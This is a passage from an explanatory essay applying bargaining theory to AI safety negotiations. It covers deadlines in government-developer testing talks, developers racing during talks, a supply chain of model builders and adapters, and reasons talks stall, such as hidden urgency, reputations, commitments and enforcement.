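| 11 | Developer | 11.6 days |
| 52 | Government | 25.1 days |
| 53 | Developer | 24.0 days |

Close to the deadline, the outcome depends almost entirely on who makes the last offer. Even a developer that loses 10 percent a week can get nearly the whole surplus if it makes that offer. About a year before the deadline, the last offer makes a difference of only one day, and the outcome again depends on the parties' impatience.

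These figures assume that both sides believe the talks will end at the deadline. Sometimes the talks must end then, for instance when a legal authority to sign expires and nobody can renew it. A deadline is harder to believe when one party sets it, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. There may still be a surplus to share after the date passes, and that party would usually do better to keep talking than to give up its share. If it has an outside option that beats further talks, it may well leave, but it could have left on any other day, so the date adds little.

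A deadline is also credible if abandoning it would do enough harm to the side that set it. According to Muthoo, governments sometimes make public statements before trade talks so that backing down will hurt them. In the testing example, a government that let its deadline pass and reopened the talks could still expect about 25 days of testing, so the developer should believe its threat to stop only if the embarrassment of backing down would be worse than losing those 25 days. If the developer sets the deadline, a loss equal to about 5 days would be enough. The side that expects more from open-ended talks therefore finds it harder to convince the other side that it will end them.

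Negotiators with a real deadline often try to hide it. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019), a paper about group voting, summarizes research by Moore in which people expected to do worse if they revealed their deadlines, although theory predicts the opposite. They may be wrong partly because one party's deadline ends the talks for both. A developer that has to sign by Friday and keeps quiet about it will hurry alone, while the government bargains as if it had months. Whether revealing the date would help depends on who makes the final offer. If only one round remains and a coin toss decides who makes the offer, the test lasts either 0 or 30 days, an average of 15, which is much better for the developer than 25.

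With complete information, the parties sign in the first round even when there is a deadline. To explain why so many real deals arrive at the last minute, economists usually assume that one side doesn't know something. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (Fuchs and Skrzypacz, 2013) models talks in which one party's value for the deal is private and the other side cannot commit to its offers. Some agreements come gradually before the deadline, and a cluster comes exactly at it. A party that gains little from a deal has reason to wait, because it expects better offers later. Worse consequences for missing the deadline lead to more deals, but also to a larger share of deals at the last moment. A government that threatened to block a release entirely might therefore make agreement more likely and still be negotiating on the final night. Extending the deadline can raise or lower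 the total value of the agreements.

Negotiators can also cause delay by bluffing about their character or about how much time is left. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) shows that reasonable negotiators may imitate people who never give in, and will risk missing a deadline whose exact date nobody knows. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), only the proposer knows whether the last round has arrived. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps repeating its preferred offer and concedes, if at all, only in the last round, so a concession reveals that this is the last round. The proposer concedes because the other side might reject a bad final offer, believing that more time remains. This works less well if the proposer can also make intermediate offers, and impatient parties may then agree immediately.

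### Launch dates, rivals, accidents and elections

None of these models was built for AI, so matching real events to them takes some judgment. The right match depends on whether the parties can still make the deal after the event, and on what each is left with if they cannot.

A launch date is seldom a deadline in the sense used in bargaining theory, because the developer chose it and can move it, and the government's clearance will still be worth something a week later. The date mostly makes the developer more impatient as it approaches. Sales from launching without the clearance are a disagreement payoff if the developer can keep negotiating after the launch, and an outside option only if launching would end the talks.

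Rivals can create impatience or a risk of breakdown. A competitor that takes a few customers every week makes the developer more impatient and so lengthens the test. A single release that could make the developer's model obsolete is more like a breakdown risk. It resembles another of Muthoo's examples, in which an outsider discovers a better technology while two firms are still arguing over the returns from theirs. The government may also lose its deal if the rival's model is released, and the earlier calculation suggests that such a risk could even shorten the test. This depends on the government having no alternative. If it could arrange the same tests with the rival, it would have little to fear from the release, and the risk would not help the developer.

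A serious accident might end the talks because the government decides to legislate instead. Suppose neither side minds waiting, and that after an accident the government could impose rules as valuable to it as 20 days of testing, while the developer would get nothing. That leaves only 10 days to bargain over. The Nash bargaining solution splits these equally, so the government gets 25 days in all. The fear of an accident therefore strengthens a government that would gain powers from one, though much less if it expects voters to blame it for having negotiated too long.

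Neither side can move an election, but it is a true deadline only if the next government would not want a deal. Otherwise, talks can often resume with whoever wins, so both sides compare today's offer with what they expect from the next government. A developer that hopes for an easier counterpart can wait, but officials who want to announce an agreement before they leave office have a reason to hurry that is unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

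### Wanting a deal soon and wanting less danger

People who fear an AI system have reason to want strict safety terms, and they may also want them quickly. These two wishes can conflict in a negotiation.

Suppose the government comes to think that the developer's AI model is twice as dangerous as it had believed. If each day of testing is now worth twice as much to it and nothing else has changed, the bargaining model still predicts a test of about 25 days. The government values the deal more, but it still loses 2 percent of that value each week, so it is as patient as before.

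The result changes if the public is already using the model and the safeguards begin only when the parties sign, because each week of talks then exposes people to more harm. Suppose this lowers the government's discount factor to 0.90, the same as the developer's. With very short rounds, the agreed test shrinks from 25.2 days to 15. The government accepts the shorter test because holding out for a longer one would prolong the period without safeguards.

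If the developer instead keeps the model off the market until they agree, delay itself provides protection. Suppose an endless stalemate would be worth as much to the government as 10 days of testing. The parties then have only 20 days left to divide, and the government gets most of those because it is patient, so the test lasts 26.8 days.

A safety-minded developer can face the same difficulty when it negotiates with a less worried rival over a joint slowdown. If both keep racing during the talks, the more worried company suffers more from every week without a pact, so it may agree to slow down more than its rival does. It can hardly hide its worry to get better terms if it also wants the public and lawmakers to take the danger seriously.

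An interim arrangement would separate the two kinds of urgency. If the developer restricted the model's use during the talks, the government could take its time over the permanent terms. But the developer might refuse, because it would give up the pressure on the government that was getting it a shorter test.

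## What changes when developers keep competing while they talk?

In the alternating-offer model, only time passes between a refusal and the next offer. AI developers, however, keep training and selling models during their talks, and they can choose how hard to compete. A developer that dislikes its rival's offer could speed up, or slow down for a while in the hope of a better one. These choices affect what each side earns without a deal, so they can also affect the deal.

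Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, changed Rubinstein's model so that both parties choose an action after each refusal. The two actions together determine what each party earns until the next offer, so the disagreement payoff is no longer fixed. In their version, a new surplus arrives every round, and an agreement binds the parties forever. Busch and Wen had in mind firms that might merge and parties renewing a contract. They built on models of wage talks, in which a union that refuses an offer can either strike or keep working at the old wage. They did not write about AI, so the application to a race between AI developers and the labels below are not theirs.

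### Two examples

Suppose developers A and B are negotiating a lasting safety pact that is worth 1 per round to the two of them together. Whenever one of them refuses an offer, each decides whether to race or hold back until the next offer. Busch and Wen work through two sets of payoffs:

| During a round without a deal | First example: A, B | Second example: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
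| A holds back, B races | −0.2, 0.6 | −1.1, 0.9 |
| A races, B holds back | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.9, −1.1 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both examples are prisoner's dilemmas. Each developer earns more in the current round by racing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both hold back than if both race.

In the simplest equilibrium of the first example, both developers race after every refusal. They earn nothing until they agree, as in the basic model, so if both have the same discount factor, d, and A proposes first, A gets 1/(1 + d) of the surplus. When d is 0.9, A's share is 0.53.

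In another equilibrium, A gets only 0.32. Both developers still race after A refuses an offer, but after B refuses one, A holds back while B races. B then earns 0.6 in that round, so it will turn down offers it would otherwise accept.

A loses 0.2 by holding back and could avoid the loss by racing. It holds back because B makes up for the loss in its next offer. The extra share lasts forever, so it can be small: 0.2(1 − d)/d, or about 0.022 per round. After paying this compensation, B's gain from the round is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Let x be A's share when A proposes, and z its share when B proposes, before any compensation. The two indifference conditions are now:

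- B is indifferent between accepting A's offer and refusing it: 1 − x = 0.4(1 − d) + d(1 − z).
- A is indifferent between accepting B's offer and refusing it: z = d·x.

The factor (1 − d) converts a one-time payoff into a constant per-round payoff with the same total value. Solving the two equations gives x = 0.6/(1 + d), which is about 0.32 when d is 0.9.

B also has to want to pay the compensation when the time comes. If it offers less, both developers switch to the equilibrium in which they race after every refusal. B could then keep at most 0.53 of the surplus, compared with 0.69 if it pays. With these payoffs, the threat is enough to make B pay whenever the discount factor is above about 0.58.

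If the developers swap roles, so that B holds back after A's refusals, A gets 0.72. A's share can therefore be as low as 0.32 or as high as 0.72, even though the two developers have equal urgency and identical payoffs. Relative urgency alone no longer determines the terms, which also depend on how each developer expects the other to behave after a refusal.

The second example has only one equilibrium. If A holds back while B races, A loses 1.1 compared with racing, but B earns only 0.9, which is too little to compensate A. Mutual restraint fails for a similar reason, since each developer could gain 0.5 by racing while the other holds back, and the other earns only 0.4 from mutual restraint. Both therefore race after every refusal, and A gets 0.53 in the first round.

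A stronger temptation to race thus makes the talks more predictable. The temptation matters only relative to what restraint is worth to the other side. Busch and Wen show that the value of the pact does not affect whether there are several equilibria, so making the pact more attractive would not remove the ambiguity in the first example.

The chance to sign a pact can also undermine informal restraint. If the developers in the second example could never sign anything, they could still hold back together by each threatening to race forever if the other raced. Racing would bring 0.9 once and then nothing, compared with 0.4 in every round for restraint, so the threat would work for any discount factor above about 0.56. When they can sign a pact, the next offer may end the game. That one offer then has to contain the whole reward for restraint, and in the second example the other developer would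 have to give up too much to provide it. Neither developer is worse off for this in the model, because the pact gives each at least 0.47.

### Delay between well-informed developers

With the payoffs of the first example, talks can also last a long time. As the discount factor approaches 1, each developer's worst equilibrium share approaches 0.3. Busch and Wen prove that if both sides are patient enough, every feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their worst share is an equilibrium. For example, the developers can race for a long time and then split the surplus equally, which can waste nearly 40 percent of the surplus. They can also never sign and earn 0.4 each by holding back in every round.

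To sustain a delay, each proposer demands the whole surplus until a particular round, and the other side refuses. If either side deviates, for instance by making a reasonable offer too early, both switch to the equilibrium that is worst for that side. Neither side is hiding anything, and both know that they are wasting time.

These results arise because the developers can adjust how hard they compete in response to what happens in the talks. If both could commit in advance to what they will do in each round without a deal, there would again be a single outcome, with immediate agreement, even if they kept competing during the talks.

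When the payoffs from racing are fixed at u1 for A and u2 for B, A's share as the first proposer is (1 + d·u1 − u2)/(1 + d). For example, if racing earns A 0.3 per round and B 0.1, A gets 0.62 instead of 0.53. A developer that does better in the race therefore gets a better deal. In Busch and Wen's model, a party's earnings help it only if they come in rounds when it has just refused an offer. Its earnings in rounds when it proposes make no difference, because its offer only has to match what the other side would get by refusing.

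These results require each party to see what the other did after each refusal. Busch and Wen argue that if some actions were hidden, the range of outcomes would usually shrink but the main conclusions would still hold. They also assume that the two parties together can never do better without a deal than with one. For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that every round is the same. A developer that races this month may start next month with a lead, and a dangerous model is still dangerous in the next round.

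### What developers lose without a deal

The payoffs in the table are invented. Researchers use models of AI competition to estimate what racing is worth to developers, and therefore how much they could gain by agreeing to slow down.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

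The number of firms also matters. Above a critical number, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Leaving the race is therefore a poor outside option. Firms in a crowded field should have a lot to gain from a joint slowdown, although having more parties can also make it harder to reach one.

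Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number. With fewer firms than that, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster, but with more firms they add to the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on how many firms there are.

In this model, a firm that credibly commits to move more slowly can benefit, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. In the prisoner's dilemmas above, by contrast, racing is the best choice in the current round whatever the other developer does, and a developer that slows down alone gains nothing unless the other has a reason to compensate it. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, a unilateral safety commitment is a smaller concession than it looks, because competitors automatically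 slow down in response.

More firms do not mean more danger in every model. Polborn (2025), one of the same economists working alone, found in an earlier model that extra competitors make each one less reckless, and that the danger comes from having at least two. Only the most reckless player in that model determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, especially if their technologies are similar, but can also make each wait for the others to go first and reveal the risks. When firms wait like this, the lack of a deal may delay useful products.

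Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose only once, so no firm can react to what another has done. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

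The outcome depends on the risk of disaster from racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as a single constant rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's progress, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Between these limits, both pacing and universal racing are equilibria.

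In one of their numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the rate of disaster is 0.9. For two firms that start level, pacing together is worth about 16 percent more to each than racing. But suppose a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout. The firm that slowed down ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. The obstacle here is that neither firm is confident the other will slow down too. A pact could give them that confidence, and in principle neither would then want to break the pact.

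If the rate is below 0.5, a pact would not benefit the firms, because both earn more by racing. The public might still gain a great deal from a slowdown, since Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as a cost of disaster. A government would then have to pay the firms to slow down or force them to.

Patience plays a different role here than in bargaining over shares. If the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research, more patient firms find pacing easier to sustain because they give more weight to dangers that come late in the race. Faster safety research helps too. At intermediate levels of risk, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing then survives only if the time between development and release is short enough. An outside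 evaluator that reports on internal models could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Under a range of conditions in its model, firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it, and the prospect of a larger shared catastrophe does not restrain them. The two papers probably disagree because they differ on what restraint can achieve. If a rival will deploy anyway, a firm faces the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too. The 2025 paper suggests making firms legally liable for harm. It also warns that verification can slow the race during development but make the final stage less stable.

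Restraint is harder if it is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart. When the risk is high, both firms would like to stop, but neither wants to be first. If each learns of the other's decision only after a long delay, both may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each thinks the other may be the kind of firm that never stops. Faster monitoring does not always help, because it also makes a firm more willing to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. A pact to pause for a limited time, with a right to restart, avoids some of this difficulty.

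### An early model of voluntary commitments

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulated 100 development teams that race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy successful strategies. A team can follow safety precautions, which take time and money, or ignore them and risk a disaster that would wipe out its winnings.

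Suppose ignoring the precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, the teams are collectively better off taking the risk. Above 78 percent, caution spreads by itself. In between, the teams would do better if all were careful, but careless strategies spread.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of teams pledge to be careful. The pledge counts only if both teams make it, and a team that breaks it loses speed as a penalty. In one version, the other team imposes the penalty and loses some speed itself. In another, an outside institution imposes it. Teams that never pledged can take risks without punishment.

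At low risk, teams that openly refuse to pledge come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful teams pledge, keep their word if the other team has pledged too, and punish the other team if it cheats. They race against any team that refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage over them. At higher risk, the most common teams are careful without any pledge. Penalties from an institution work about as well as penalties from the other team. If punishing hurts the punisher a lot compared with the harm it does to the cheater, some teams pledge and then cheat.

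When risk was low, punishing every careless team, whether or not it had pledged, led to too much caution by Han and colleagues' standard. But that standard counts only the developers' payoffs. A gamble with a 30 percent chance of disaster counts as desirable because the harm falls on the team that took it, an assumption that would not fit an AI accident that hurt the public. The model also leaves out bargaining over terms. Teams accept or reject the whole pledge, and they copy others instead of working out what a rival would concede.

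### Bargaining along the supply chain

A developer also bargains with the companies that build products on its models, and these talks can affect how much each spends on safety. One of the simpler examples from Laufer and colleagues shows how much safety can be lost when a weak rule applies only to the company adapting the model. In this example, the product's revenue equals its final level of safety, and the developer and the adapting company each pay the square of the safety they add.

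Suppose the builder and the adapter split the revenue equally. Without any rule, the builder raises safety to 0.25, the adapter then raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of about 0.19. Suppose a regulator then requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below what the companies were already achieving. The builder can now do nothing and leave the adapter to reach 0.49 alone. The builder's profit rises to about 0.25 and the adapter's falls almost to zero, while the product becomes slightly less safe.

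The loss of safety can be larger. With the same payoffs, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by almost a quarter. The range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.5 if the builder gets only a fifth of the revenue, because the builder then gains less by leaving the work to the adapter. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of the model, some weak minimum backfires unless one company takes all the revenue.

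If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the builder and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this with an informal promise, because once the builder had done its part, the adapter would earn more by adding less safety than it had promised. A rule that binds both companies removes this temptation, and Laufer and colleagues note that both would be willing to pay for one.

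Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring in a model with one provider and several competing customers. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and the lack of direct competition between adapters in their model. In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each customer over the fee for using its AI. Customers can then invest in further safety training before they compete for sales. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

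Competition generally leads the customers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower a company's costs and help it win sales from its rivals, but the rivals' losses cancel out part of the gain for the industry. The provider invests too little by the same measure, because it has already paid for its safety work by the time it bargains over fees, and the customers keep part of the benefit. If it gets half of the gains, for example, safety work that costs 1 and creates gains of 1.5 returns only 0.75, so the provider will not do it. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels for either the provider or its customers raise safety investment, but very strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

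Neither model includes pressure to reach a deal quickly. In Laufer and colleagues' model, standard formulas determine the revenue split before anyone invests, and there are no rounds of offers and no penalty for delay. Tsoy cites alternating offers as a justification for the fee formula, but bargaining power in that formula is a fixed number that does not depend on how much either side loses by waiting.

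Urgency could enter Tsoy's model through that number, since discount rates determine the weights in the Nash bargaining solution when offers follow each other quickly. Tsoy does not make this application. If the provider had the hurried developer's discount rate from the testing example and its customers had the government's, the provider would get about 16 percent of the gains. Safety work would then pay for itself only if it created gains of more than six times its cost. A provider that expected to be in a hurry when it sold its model would have less reason to make the model safe beforehand, even if nobody asked it to give up a safety commitment.

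## Why do talks stall or fail when a deal would benefit both sides?

In the alternating-offer model, two fully informed parties agree immediately if they can divide the surplus finely and the deal will bind them. Real negotiators can take months, and some give up on deals that both would have preferred to nothing. Developers that keep competing while they talk can delay even when neither is hiding anything, but talks also stall for reasons unrelated to competition. Economists and political scientists have identified several of these reasons by relaxing the model's assumptions one at a time. They were studying wages, treaties and wars, so applying their explanations to AI takes some judgment. Distinguishing the explanations matters because they call for different remedies. For example, letting the other side inspect a company's accounts may end a standoff over hidden costs, but it won't help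 when nobody can check whether a promise is kept.

### Hidden urgency

In the testing example, a developer that loses 10 percent of a deal's value each week accepts 24.9 days of testing if it proposes first. A developer that loses only 2 percent a week, as the government does, accepts 14.8 days. If the government can't tell which kind of developer it faces, an impatient one will claim to be patient, so the government can't rely on the claim alone.

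A developer can prove that it is patient by waiting. A hurried developer avoids 5.1 days of testing if it admits its urgency and 15.2 days if the government believes it is patient. It would wait up to ten weeks for the better terms, but after eleven weeks they would be worth only 4.8 days to it, less than it would get by admitting its urgency at the start. Holding out for eleven weeks therefore shows that a developer is patient. A patient developer would be willing to wait that long because the better terms would still be worth 12.1 days to it. The delay wastes about a fifth of the deal's value for both sides, but without it the government would have no reason to believe a developer that claims to be patient.

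If both sides are trying to prove they can hold out, the talks become a *war of attrition*, in which each endures the delay in the hope that the other will give in first. Fearon describes a case with two possible deals, one better for each party. For each party, the better deal is worth 1 more per week than the worse one. Without a deal, each party loses between 1 and 2 per week compared with accepting the worse deal, and each knows only its own loss. At a discount rate of 10 percent a week, a party that loses 1.9 a week gives in after about half a week, one that loses 1.5 after four weeks, and one that loses 1.1 after 17. The party that loses less per week gets the better deal, but both lose from the delay.

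Theorists disagree about how much delay to expect. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* describes earlier models in which only one party has a secret and the parties can exchange offers quickly. These models predict almost no delay, because the uninformed party settles for what it would get from the strongest opponent it might face. By that logic, the government would immediately agree to about 15 days of testing, and a hurried developer would benefit from the government's ignorance without waiting. Long standoffs are easier to explain when both sides have secrets.

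In safety talks, both sides usually hide how urgently they need a deal. Developers rarely tell governments how soon they need the revenue from a new model, and officials have reason to hide how badly they want an agreement. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, for instance by showing the other side audited accounts. If hidden urgency is delaying a deal, credible news about either side's finances or schedule should bring a quick settlement.

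### A reputation for never yielding

Negotiators can also be unsure whether the other side is obstinate. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that each side knows how much delay hurts the other, but that each has a small chance of being obstinate. An obstinate party always demands the same share and refuses anything less, and an ordinary party can gain by pretending to be obstinate.

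Suppose the government proposes a compromise, revealing that it is flexible, while the developer might still be obstinate. If the two sides can exchange offers quickly, the government does best to accept the developer's demand immediately, since holding out would only delay the deal. Because proposing a compromise therefore leads to giving in completely, both sides stick to their opening demands until one accepts the other's in full.

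In equilibrium, each side gives in at a rate that makes the other just willing to keep waiting. If the parties demand shares a1 and a2, which add up to more than 1, party 1 gives in at the rate

r2(1 − a1)/(a1 + a2 − 1).

Suppose the developer and the government each demand 18 of the 30 days, a deal loses 10 percent of its value to both sides with each week of delay, and each side has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate. Each side gives in at a rate of about 21 percent a week. The probability that a side still holding out is obstinate rises from 5 percent at the start to 22 percent after seven weeks and 100 percent after about 14, by which time every flexible negotiator has given in. On average, delay wastes about a fifth of the surplus, although the chance that both sides are obstinate is only 1 in 400.

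Patience helps here too. If the government loses only 2 percent a week, the developer gives in at the start about 91 percent of the time. The government has to give in fairly quickly to keep the impatient developer waiting, so a government that holds firm soon looks obstinate. The developer starts in the weaker position because the government would need only about 14 weeks to convince it completely that it won't give in, while the developer would need 74 weeks to convince the government.

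Abreu and Gul also find that as obstinate negotiators become extremely rare, delay disappears and each party's share becomes inversely proportional to its discount rate, provided there are enough obstinate types with different demands. The basic model gives the same result when offers follow each other quickly, so its main prediction can hold even if there is a small chance that a negotiator is obstinate. It may not hold if the deadline is uncertain. Fanning finds that if the obstinate types make fixed demands and nobody knows exactly when the deadline will come, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient either side is. In the testing example, that would mean 15 days instead of 25.

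Talks can fail without stalling when one side has an alternative partner. In *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, Fanning (2022) studies a buyer who privately knows what the purchase and going elsewhere are each worth. When obstinate bargainers are very rare, there is hardly any delay, but the buyer sometimes leaves even though a deal could have benefited both sides. A ministry with a second AI supplier might do the same.

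There is some evidence that people do imitate obstinate negotiators. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, added Abreu and Gul's obstinate types to a laboratory game and found that subjects copied those types.

If reputation is the obstacle, opening demands should stay fixed until one side accepts the other's terms almost entirely. News about costs should make little difference, since both sides already know them, but news about past behaviour could matter a lot. For example, a developer will find it hard to convince a customer that it never relaxes its safety terms if the customer learns that it quietly did so for someone else.

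### Tying one's own hands

A negotiator can also make itself unable to yield. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants to convince the seller that he will not go above $16,000. He can make $16,000 his real limit by making an enforceable bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more. The seller then does better to accept $16,000 than to lose the sale.

Union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks, so that they would lose their jobs if they conceded anything. A developer could publish a safety commitment and tell its staff and customers that it will never relax it. Schelling stresses that the other side must see the commitment and believe that nobody can undo it. The bet on the house is weak because the seller could pay the other bettor a small sum to release the buyer. Releasing a developer from a promise made to thousands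 of people would be much harder.

Schelling also argues that people commit more convincingly to principles than to numbers. His example is a union that claims it could never accept less than $2.07½ an hour, which is hard to believe when $2.02¼ is so close. Similarly, a developer may seem more credible refusing to release any model without outside testing than refusing to allow more than 23 days of testing.

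A binding final offer works best for whoever makes it first. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post and can make such offers. If each signs one before the other's letter arrives and the two offers are incompatible, neither can retreat, and they lose a deal that both wanted.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, turns Schelling's argument into a formal model. Both sides announce demands, and if these are incompatible, each decides whether to back down, with a penalty that rises with the size of the concession. If neither backs down, they start again with new demands. Suppose each week of delay makes a deal worth 10 percent less to both the developer and the government, and they expect to settle next week at 15 days each, which is worth 13.5 days now. Each has publicly demanded 16 of the 30 days. Accepting the other's demand would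 leave 14 days, which is better than waiting. But if the embarrassment of each day conceded matters as much as half a day of testing, backing down is worth only 13 days, so both hold out.

A greedy demand can backfire because accepting it would require a larger and more embarrassing concession, which strengthens the other side's resolve. In Dutta's model, bargainers agree at once if they know each other well enough to abandon any wasteful plan. In other equilibria, they agree after a delay, and their demands start out extreme and gradually soften.

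A change of wording can sometimes end an impasse. Schelling advises a negotiator to help an opponent show that a concession is consistent with its earlier position. For example, a developer that has sworn never to allow "unsupervised" use of its model might accept a new definition of supervision. If self-binding caused the impasse, at least one party would probably have publicized its position early, which a party that only wants to hide its urgency has no need to do. The final deal would probably also contain some careful redefinition.

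### Terms that do not divide

Some safety terms have very few possible versions. Suppose the government will consider only a 10-day or 20-day test, perhaps because it has just two standard procedures. The developer still loses 10 percent a week and the government 2 percent.

If both sides expect the government to insist on a 20-day test, the developer should accept immediately. But if both expect the developer to insist on a 10-day test, the government should accept that instead. The developer would then refuse a 20-day test, because accepting it would avoid only 10 days of testing, while waiting a week would avoid 20, which is worth 18 days to it now. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the government's greater patience no longer determines the result. The developer would be sure to give in only if it lost more than half the deal's value each week.

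Each side may then hold out for the version it prefers. Binmore and colleagues note that when several equilibria exist, some can involve refused offers and delay even though neither side has secrets. The main example, which counted testing in whole days, also had several equilibria, but the possible test lengths were close together. Here they are ten days apart, which makes holding out more tempting.

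Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a term with no middle version is not enough to explain why a deal fails. Suppose two states want a territory that they cannot divide. A war would give it to each with some probability and destroy part of its value, so both would do better to draw lots with the same probabilities. The deal can still fail because the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the territory. Powell compares this to arbitration, which helps two companies in a dispute only if both have to accept the ruling.

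Few governments would settle a dispute over the power to halt a model's release by tossing a coin, but they could let an independent panel decide each case, or grant the power over only some kinds of model. Either approach gives them more options than granting or refusing the power outright. The parties can also trade one term for another. Schelling describes two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Each must be carried out by one party alone, and the parties cannot pay each other. A would not do either project by itself, because it would spend 3 to gain 2, so B has to do both. But if B can credibly threaten to abandon both unless A does one, A will agree, because it then spends 3 and gains 4 from the two projects together.

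A *red line* is a term that a party says it will not trade for anything, and the red line is true if the party really won't. If both sides have true red lines that conflict, no deal would benefit both, and it makes sense for the talks to fail. If only one side has a true red line, the other can accept a deal that respects it or leave. The party with the red line may keep that term even if it badly needs an agreement, but its urgency should still lead it to concede more on the terms it is willing to trade, such as price or the length of testing.

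This gives negotiators a reason to pretend that ordinary preferences are red lines. Outsiders can learn something about whether a red line is real from how a party responds when the other side offers more on an unrelated term. If the party eventually accepts, the red line was a preference it was willing to trade. If the party refuses every trade but accepts new wording that changes what the red line allows in practice, the red line was probably a commitment it wanted to escape. Anthropic's red lines in its dispute with the Pentagon raise the question of which kind they were. If talks stall only because a term has too few possible versions, they should resume once someone finds a way to split the term or link it to something else.

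### Promises that are hard to enforce

The parties may also doubt that a deal will last, especially if no court can enforce it. Fearon models this situation in two phases. The parties first fight a war of attrition over which of two deals to adopt, then carry out the chosen deal as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each can gain for a while by cheating.

Suppose a slowdown pact is worth 1 per month to two developers together, and one of them receives z of this. By cheating, it could earn a per month until the other noticed, after a time L. Both would then stop cooperating forever, and each would lose c per month. If r is the monthly discount rate, the developer does better to keep its promise when

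r × L ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

A pact is therefore easier to keep if the developers care about the future, notice cheating quickly, gain little from it and lose a lot when cooperation ends. Unequal pacts are harder to keep because the developer with the smaller share has more reason to cheat. For example, if a is 2, c is 0.5 and the discount rate is 10 percent a month, an even split holds if cheating is detected within 5.1 months, but an 80–20 split holds only if it is detected within 3.3 months.

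Now suppose the only two possible pacts are 80–20 splits, one favouring each developer. The winner of the bargaining phase gets 0.6 more per month for as long as the pact lasts, so the prize for holding out is 0.6/r. In equilibria with delay, each developer gives in at a constant rate, and Fearon's formula gives the average wait:

| Discount rate per month | Longest time cheating can stay hidden | Average wait for a pact if neither gives in at once |
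|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 10 percent | 3.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 5 percent | 6.6 months | 8.6 months |

Halving the discount rate doubles both figures. More patient developers are easier to hold to a pact, but they also bargain harder over it, because winning better terms is worth more to them and they lose less by waiting. Patience therefore does not always help cooperation, although it would appear to if only the second phase, enforcement, were considered.

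The delay need not be long. In one of Fearon's examples, each side's loss from having no agreement is five times the difference in value between the deals, and both sides discount the future by 10 percent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. Delays are also shorter when the gains from cooperation will not last long, so two developers should find it easier to settle the terms of a six-month slowdown than those of a permanent one. A developer negotiating with several others has another reason to settle, because it could be left out of their deal if it holds out.

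The argument's weakest part is its assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon admits that if the parties can offer any compromise and know everything about each other, theory usually predicts immediate agreement at any level of patience. With hidden information, greater patience lengthens the delay in some equilibria but removes it in others.

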